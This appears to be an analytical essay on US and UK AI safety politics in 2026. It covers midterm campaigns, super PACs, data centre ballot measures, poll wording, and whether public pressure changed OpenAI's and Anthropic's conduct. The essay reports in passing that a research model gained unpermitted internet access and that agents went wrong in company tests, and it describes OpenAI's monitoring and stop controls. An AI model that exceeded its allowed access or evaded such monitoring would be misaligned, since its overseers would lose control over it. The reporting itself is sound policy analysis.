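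There is more agreement that an issue's prominence matters. Burstein found that public opinion had more influence on prominent issues. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion with state law on 39 policies. The law matched the majority's view only about half the time, but matched it more often on issues that received more attention.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan, argues that when voters pay little attention to a technical subject, politicians tend to defer to business leaders, who understand it and care about the result. Business loses some of this advantage when the subject becomes prominent.

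AI safety law fits this description fairly well. The public broadly agrees but gives the issue low priority, the bills are technical, and companies are active. One difference is that campaigners for stricter rules now have a lot of money too.

### What candidates campaigned on

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, calls AI a newly prominent issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots.

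Campaigns mentioned loss of control much less often, but *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Montana advertisement in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction. It also reports that the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites a count of more than 130 races in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

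Polls seem to disagree about how much this mattered to voters. The table uses figures reported by Hashim and colleagues and in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026), and Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026).

| Poll | What voters judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* and Siena, October | The most important issue for their vote, in their own words | AI or data centres, under 0.5% |
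| Reuters and Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the country | AI, 3% |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | AI data centres, 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | AI, 1% |
| NBC News exit poll | How big a factor AI and data centres were | Crucial or major, 56% |

Respondents in the first four polls had to weigh AI against every other issue, while voters in the exit poll could call both data centres and the economy major factors. The answers also overlap, because someone who blames data centres for a high electricity bill may name the cost of living as their top issue.

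AI probably decided few races. As a rough calculation, suppose 3% of voters name AI as their top issue and one in ten of them switches parties because of it, all in the same direction. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 0.6 percentage points, which would decide only a very close race.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, reaches the same judgement, except for some local races and ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives AI a larger role, arguing that anger over data centres helped the Democrats win. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. But most Republicans opposed one too, and they still overwhelmingly voted Republican.

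Reason adds that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. This may be because their opponents had also turned against data centres, which left little to disagree about. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more likely to run such advertisements.

An issue can shape policy without deciding an election. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said in a webinar that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had both become more sceptical of data centres as the vote approached. He thought they were responding to public pressure, though he hadn't seen their private polls.

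The winners also decide what Congress does next. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas, including on how companies test models before release. Hashim predicts that a law requiring tests and approval for the most powerful models will pass in early 2027. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats. The Senate count omits one seat, so they would need four or five Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. They would also need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.

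### Campaign groups on both sides

Much of the campaign money came from super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on an election if they don't coordinate with a candidate. Gage puts AI-focused super PACs' spending at $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from groups favouring lighter regulation and $44.4 million from groups favouring stricter rules or less industry influence.

| Group | Main backers | What it wants | Result |
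|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | One federal law instead of separate state laws | Lost three competitive races |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million | Binding rules for leading AI companies | Its Democrats won, but most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Less political influence for the AI industry | Every candidate they opposed lost |

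Party explains most of these results, though they look like a rout for the industry's side. Gage names four Democrats and five Republicans whom Public First supported. All the Democrats won, and all the Republicans except Pete Ricketts of Nebraska lost, so someone who knew only the candidates' parties could have predicted eight of the nine results. In one Florida district, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat a Republican backed by Public First.

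The last row is also weaker evidence than it appears. The two groups' 11 wins count Ohio senator Jon Husted's defeat twice, because both groups opposed him, and most of their other targets were Republicans running in a terrible year for their party. The Democratic wave can't explain why Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, lost, but one race doesn't show that the groups' money caused his defeat.

Anthropic was the biggest named funder on the side favoring stricter rules, so "industry against safety" is also a misleading description of the contest. The company may sincerely want the rules and also expect to cope with them better than its rivals.

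Hashim expects the results to make lawmakers less afraid of industry groups, which could matter more to a safety bill than any of the races did. Leading the Future has more than $20 million left and says it is looking ahead to 2028.

### The data centre votes

On the same day, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC described all of them as restrictions, but the breakdown in Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*, shows that 13 would have supported or allowed development.

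Voters rejected all 13 ballot measures that would have granted permissions. They approved 27 of the 28 that would have imposed restrictions, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month pauses, so they were not simply voting against whatever was on the ballot.

The places that voted were not typical of the country. Ohio had about half of the measures, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, notes that citizens, not officials, started more than half. People usually organise a vote where they are already angry. In the exit polls, large majorities across the country still opposed having a data centre nearby.

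Their worries were about water, electricity, land and noise, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), and had little to do with misuse or loss of control. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. A resident could vote for a ban without knowing what an AI agent is, or vote against it despite being terrified of superintelligence, because they expect the company to build elsewhere.

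Some wider unease about AI probably played a part. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whom Mills quotes, heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless" and wonder whether they would expand surveillance. Explaining that data centres supported GPS and Netflix did little to win them over. Their distrust of the industry doesn't mean they understood how its systems could cause a catastrophe.

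### Whether the anger will carry over

Some advocates see everyday grievances as the best way to get stronger AI laws. The AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry's power, argues for policies based on people's everyday lives. Lawmakers who have learned that voters reward opposition to a technology company may be more willing to require safety tests.

Local anger has led to national law before. In 1978, residents of Love Canal, a New York neighbourhood built around a chemical dump, protested about toxic waste. Two years later, Congress created the Superfund programme to clean up such sites across the country. But that law addressed the harm people were angry about, whereas safety tests for AI models do not affect electricity bills.

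Public anger may not lead to AI regulation. The journalist Casey Newton, whose argument is summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), points out that anger at social media after 2016 never produced meaningful regulation from Congress. He also warns that banning data centres is not the same as regulating AI, because companies can move them to other states or countries.

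Data centre limits might still slow AI development. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term pauses could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity. People who want more time for safety research may welcome a delay, but it wouldn't require companies to use the time for that research.

Linking AI safety to environmental concerns could also reduce support for safety. In the September AP-NORC poll, Labow found that Democrats and Republicans gave similar priority to human control of AI but differed more over limiting environmental harm. A campaign that combined the two might turn agreement on human control into a partisan dispute. Opposition to local data centres comes from both parties, so the risk is greater in Congress than in a town vote.

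Anger over utility bills may persuade lawmakers that they have to act on AI, but it gives them little guidance on what a safety law should require.

### General and specific support

In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 91% of Americans considered it important for the United States to establish "guardrails" for AI, and 86% supported independent safety standards that might slow its development.

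The two figures are close, but the one for independent standards is more useful to a lawmaker. "Guardrails" could mean an age limit for chatbots, a ban on superintelligence or anything in between, so people who want very different laws can all say yes. Independent standards at least mean that companies can't write all their own rules. Somebody would still have to decide who sets the standards, which models they cover and what happens when a model fails.

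Specific proposals also deal with different parts of the problem:

| Measure | What it would do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Tell officials about a serious failure | The company has to notice the failure first |
| Independent standards | Let outsiders decide what counts as safe enough | Experts may not know how to test for some dangers |
| Testing before release | Find some dangerous abilities early | A model can do harm during the tests, as in July |
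| Shutdown powers | Let the government order a company to stop | Nobody can recall a downloaded copy |

Specific measures may also be easier to support, as conservatives' reactions in the Engagious focus groups suggested. A campaigner who asks conservatives only for "regulation" may get less support than one who proposes a specific measure.

### What poll questions leave out

Support for a policy can be lower at the ballot box than in polls. Well over 80% of Americans told pollsters in the mid-2010s that they supported background checks on private gun sales. In 2016, Nevada voters approved a law requiring these checks with 50.4% of the vote, and Maine voters rejected one by about 52% to 48%.

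Pollsters had asked about background checks in principle, but voters were deciding on detailed measures that faced an opposing campaign. In Maine, opponents argued that the rules would burden people who lent guns to friends. Some voters in both states probably supported background checks but disliked the proposed law. An AI safety bill would also have details that opponents could attack, such as which small companies it covered.

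Many AI polls don't mention a proposal's costs. The versions below show how much a question can change while the proposal stays the same.

| Question | What is wrong or useful about it |
|---|---|
| Should AI companies have to meet safety standards? | It mentions no cost, so agreeing is easy |
| Should they have to meet them if this delayed some new medicines by a year? | It asks people to give up something they may want |
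| Should American companies have to meet them if Chinese companies did not? | It tests a common objection |
| Should America tie its companies' hands while China races ahead? | It pushes people towards no |

A pollster could randomly assign the first three questions to different groups and compare the answers. The last question is as slanted as one that mentions only safety. Campaigners on both sides would dispute the assumptions about the delay and the lack of Chinese rules, so the pollster should present them as conditions rather than facts.

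Even if polls overstate support for a proposal, a majority may still back it. If a quarter of the 86% who backed independent standards changed their minds when they heard about China, about 65% would still support them. The proposal would lose its majority only if more than four in ten supporters changed their minds. But a lawmaker who expects 86% support may panic at 65%, especially if the people who changed their minds are the ones who write to lawmakers.

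### A British example

Britain shows that popular support and a large parliamentary majority may not produce a law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, and the party won comfortably. Late that year, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Of those surveyed, 72% said they would be more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product.

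By the end of 2025, the government had still not introduced the promised bill. That February, *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed it partly to align with the Trump administration. They also hoped that AI would help the economy. Keir Starmer's government had enough votes to pass the bill, but it probably saw little electoral danger in waiting. Culpepper's account would predict this pattern, though one delayed bill can't prove the account.

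### When voters misunderstand the problem

Misunderstanding can lead people to support a rule that does little about the danger they fear:

| What voters believe | A rule they may favour | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a local data centre makes AI safe | A local ban | Models that companies train elsewhere |
| AI can only do what people tell it to do | Identity checks and penalties for users | Agents that go wrong in a company's own tests |
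| Programmers can find and delete a harmful behaviour | An order to remove it | The company may not know how |

The first rule may be sensible for protecting the town's water. It becomes a mistake only if voters or lawmakers think it also deals with loss of control, because lawmakers then have less reason to return to the subject.

People who support a good rule without understanding it may also abandon it when someone attacks it. A possible example is the measure in Harwood, North Dakota, the only one that the industry's side won on 3 November. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, explains that the measure would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. It was milder than the bans that passed elsewhere, but it lost by 325 votes to 105.

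The mayor and the regional chamber of commerce opposed the measure, and the chamber helped pay for mailers against it. A supporter told the Minot Daily News (*Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, 2026) that the ballot summary made the proposal sound so burdensome that he would probably have voted no if he had read only that.

That explanation comes from the losing side, and nobody seems to have polled the town beforehand, so support may have been low from the start. The mayor also denied that the vote was simply a referendum on data centres, and the measure wouldn't have affected the large data centre the city had already approved.

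Harwood is still a useful warning for supporters of AI safety standards, which also depend on outside reviews and written evidence. A review is harder to understand than a ban, and opponents can dismiss it as red tape. Supporters need to explain what the review is for before opponents send out mailers. People who know that a company's own tests can miss dangerous behaviour already have a reason to want an outside check.

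## How public understanding changes what AI companies do

AI companies can change their conduct without waiting for a law. They need customers, skilled researchers and investors, and most would rather avoid strict rules written by someone else, so a better-informed public could put pressure on them in several ways. It is hard to show that this pressure has changed what companies do, because engineers also learn from the incidents that alarm the public, and a company's next steps could result from what they learned or from the public's reaction.

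### Four channels

| Channel | How the public could have an effect | Evidence of public pressure | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | People cancel or choose a rival | Those who leave say why, and the company changes what they objected to | A rival's product is better or cheaper |
| Staff and recruits | Researchers resign or turn down offers | Refusals rise after public criticism, and managers change the practice | Rivals pay more |
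| Investors | They pay less for shares or demand changes | Shares fall after criticism when there is no other news | The whole market falls |
| Fear of regulation | A company acts early to make a strict law less likely | It drops the measure once the bill fails | A technical finding gave it reason to act anyway |

When a company changes a practice after public criticism, the timing alone is weak evidence that the criticism caused the change. The evidence is stronger if the company had defended the practice, learned nothing new about its technology, and then changed what its critics had complained about.

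### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. Its reasons were the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy.

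Outside pressure may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to rewrite its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that AI companies were under more scrutiny, and Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to sell shares, seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. But the general public probably had little influence, since most people in the August dial tests hadn't heard of the Hugging Face break-in. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, date the surge in public attention to the days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 9 September, three weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

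The second pause came while public attention was high. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Publicity may have made managers quicker to stop than they had been before the July break-in, but they may also have been more cautious because they had seen what ignoring the earlier warning signs led to. We would need to see the company's internal discussions to know which mattered more.

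The new rules changed OpenAI's practices. Before the summer, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. By November, it had also cut off live internet access during training of its most advanced models and built a system that could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These are OpenAI's own figures, but a company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen less demanding measures.

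### Anthropic's draft bill

The clearest response to criticism in 2026 concerned an AI safety bill. Anthropic had been showing the confidential draft to members of Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. A spokesperson at first defended its contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

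*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would first have to convince a federal court. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

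Anthropic's draft bill angered AI safety advocates. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, and that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI objected that evaluators would not need a licence. He expected them to compete by offering AI companies the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

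Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics within four days of the leak. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his answers at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

| Criticism | Cimino's answer | What he promised |
|---|---|---|
| The bill overrides too much state law | States should keep an important role, including in standards for evaluators | To reword this part |
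| It makes blocking a model too hard | Courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody can use the power | More discussion |
| It sets the risk threshold too high | The figures came from California law, but it is probably time to re-evaluate them | More discussion |

Criticism almost certainly caused the promise to reword the bill. Anthropic had just defended the draft, no new technical finding had appeared, and Cimino addressed the complaints one by one. But the critics were lawyers, campaigners and newsletter writers, not the general public. When Alvarez and colleagues surveyed registered voters in March, fewer than half had heard of Anthropic.

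The wider public may still have helped the critics indirectly. Mowshowitz argues that the thresholds were always a compromise between worried people and the industry, and that examples such as the Hugging Face break-in have strengthened the worried side. He was not satisfied with Cimino's reply. He thinks the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with advanced AI can't be undone.

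Anthropic promised only to change the wording of a proposal, which reveals little about how it builds or tests models. And critics could object only because someone had leaked the text.

### The November statement and investors

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the center said that Anthropic had warned about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken safety bills.

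In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson conceded nothing and said the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer could succeed commercially. The spokesperson added that the company remained "true to our vision". The reply explains why Anthropic competes at all, but it doesn't address the dropped commitments or the lobbying.

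Investors did not seem deterred either. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives the company's initial valuation as $1.5 trillion, and Nolan reports that it ended the first day at about $1.76 trillion. Many large investors had probably decided to buy before the statement appeared, and nobody knows what the price would have been without it. But they bought even though the prospectus itself had warned them of existential risks.

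Investors can also push a company the other way. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, June 2026) identified the problem as the government's ability to shut the company down. Shareholders may see that power as a threat to revenue, even though its supporters see it as a safeguard.

Anthropic announced a pause in releases twelve days after the statement, but the company said its safeguards needed to catch up, so the statement may not have caused the pause. The pause also doesn't address the main charge, because a company can stop releasing models to the public and still use them to build better ones. But it is hard to dismiss the pause as a way to sell shares, since Anthropic had already sold them.

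### Customers

Anthropic refused to allow some military uses of its models, which led to a dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026 and gave customers an unusually clear choice. Awareness and use of Claude both rose that spring.

We would expect this if some people had switched to Claude out of approval, but neither increase shows that they did. People can start using Claude without giving up ChatGPT, and they may start for other reasons, such as a colleague recommending it for writing software. A better test would be to follow the same people from before the dispute, record which subscriptions they cancelled, and ask them why. In June, ChatGPT still had far more users than Claude.

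Even if many people did switch, they can't have caused the refusal, because it came first. At most, the new customers made refusing less costly for Anthropic and might encourage another company to refuse next time. They would also have been rewarding a position on surveillance and weapons, so a company can learn little from their switching about whether customers would pay for better protection against loss of control.

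Use and distrust of AI have grown together. Young adults, for instance, use AI more than older adults but are more negative about it. People can reasonably use AI while distrusting it. A student gets the whole benefit of a chatbot's help with an essay, while cancelling one subscription does almost nothing to reduce a danger to everyone. Someone who distrusts all the companies has no better one to switch to, and employees often use whatever their employer has bought.

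A business typically brings an AI company more revenue than an individual user. A customer that spends $100,000 a year pays about as much as 417 people on a $20 monthly plan, and Anthropic has thousands of customers of at least that size. A hospital or bank that refused to buy from AI companies that hadn't had an outside safety review could therefore have more influence than a large consumer boycott. The people who choose software for large organisations may be an important audience for communicators.

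### Staff

Researchers are harder to replace than subscribers, and they know what happens inside the company. Some have left over safety before. Nolan recounts that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. It is far from clear that their leaving to start another AI company slowed anyone down.

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had a quicker effect on what companies said. Within days, the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Anthropic defended its record, claiming "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Coxon's post probably made it easier for executives to speak openly, but calling for everyone to slow down doesn't commit any company to anything.

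Public criticism has changed how AI companies treat departing staff. In May 2024, Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI risked losing valuable shares unless they agreed never to criticise the company. Within about a week, OpenAI had told former employees that it would not enforce those terms. A critical forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, alleges that Anthropic also used such clauses and gave them up only after the criticism of OpenAI. If so, public pressure on OpenAI also changed Anthropic's conduct.

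### What outsiders can find out

The public can't object to conduct it doesn't know about. Much of what people know about the July break-in comes from OpenAI's own reports. Outside evaluators such as METR can check parts of a company's account, but they depend on the company for access and on its staff for candid answers. A dispute over three dismissals in October therefore matters beyond the people involved.

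The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The researchers released an open letter on 8 October and the company publicly defended itself the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

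OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what they had shared. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

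Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company that has just had a serious security failure has good reason to control information that could help an attacker, and the researchers could have broken a rule while acting in good faith. The text of the policy and an account from METR of what it received would help settle the question.

The researchers also feared that how OpenAI talked about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure what is safe to tell an evaluator, and the cautious ones will say less.

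### Messaging or conduct

Sceptics say, with plenty of evidence, that companies respond to public concern mainly by changing what they say and what they lobby for. After the summer's incidents, the leading companies settled on the mild word "pacing", and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Altman said that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum", but eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called OpenAI's pause narrower than the word implies.

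The companies have also weakened their promises as they have grown. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe, which the company removed in February 2026. That spring and summer, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning about AI while offering customers extra or free use of their coding tools, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*.

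Their lobbying has been mixed. Munis (2026) reports that the two companies backed opposing bills in Illinois on what should happen when AI causes a disaster. In September, Anthropic broke with other technology companies over a Massachusetts bill that would require independent evaluations every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. A month later, Anthropic was defending a federal draft that safety advocates considered weak.

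The best reply to the sceptics is that some of the changes were expensive. OpenAI said its new security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and Anthropic gave up sales by holding back new models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits the company with good conduct at substantial cost, but also describes deeply disappointing decisions. The sceptics are right about most of what directly followed public criticism, such as the promise about the draft bill. But the more expensive changes mostly followed something the companies found in their own systems. Public pressure may have made the companies act sooner or more openly, but there is little evidence that it was the main cause.

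A voluntary pause is also easy to end. Anthropic's release pause in November might do more for safety than the promise it deleted in February, but with the promise, outsiders knew in advance when the company ought to stop.

### When pressure backfires

Warnings can advertise a product's power, as critics of company heads have long complained. The State of AI concedes that talk of doom has been good for Anthropic, but doubts that the company staged September's bad publicity, because no bank selling Anthropic's shares would want such headlines just before a listing. Campaigners can still advertise a product by accident. Saying "This model is so powerful that it could bring down a bank" may frighten voters and also impress buyers. A warning that "the company's tests failed to contain this model" would help sales much less.

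A more serious problem is that criticism can discourage companies from being honest. Suppose two companies each have ten dangerous incidents a year. One monitors its models well, finds eight and publishes them all, while the other finds two and publishes both. If customers and journalists judge by the published total, the first company will look four times as dangerous, and both will have a reason to monitor less closely. Lawsuits may add to this pressure, since AI companies now face several over loss of control, and plaintiffs can use a detailed incident report as evidence.

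Companies may also learn to promise less. The organisers of the November statement singled out Anthropic because it calls itself a safety company, although they said its rivals were racing too. They reasoned that a false reputation for safety could attract staff and money to a dangerous project. But rivals might conclude that the easiest way to avoid such criticism is to make no safety commitments.

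Campaigners can reduce these effects by criticising companies for silence as well as for incidents. They can ask every company the same questions, including what it monitors, who checks its reports and what its staff may tell an evaluator. A law requiring all developers to report serious incidents would help more, because a company could no longer protect its reputation by staying quiet about its incidents while its rivals reported theirs.
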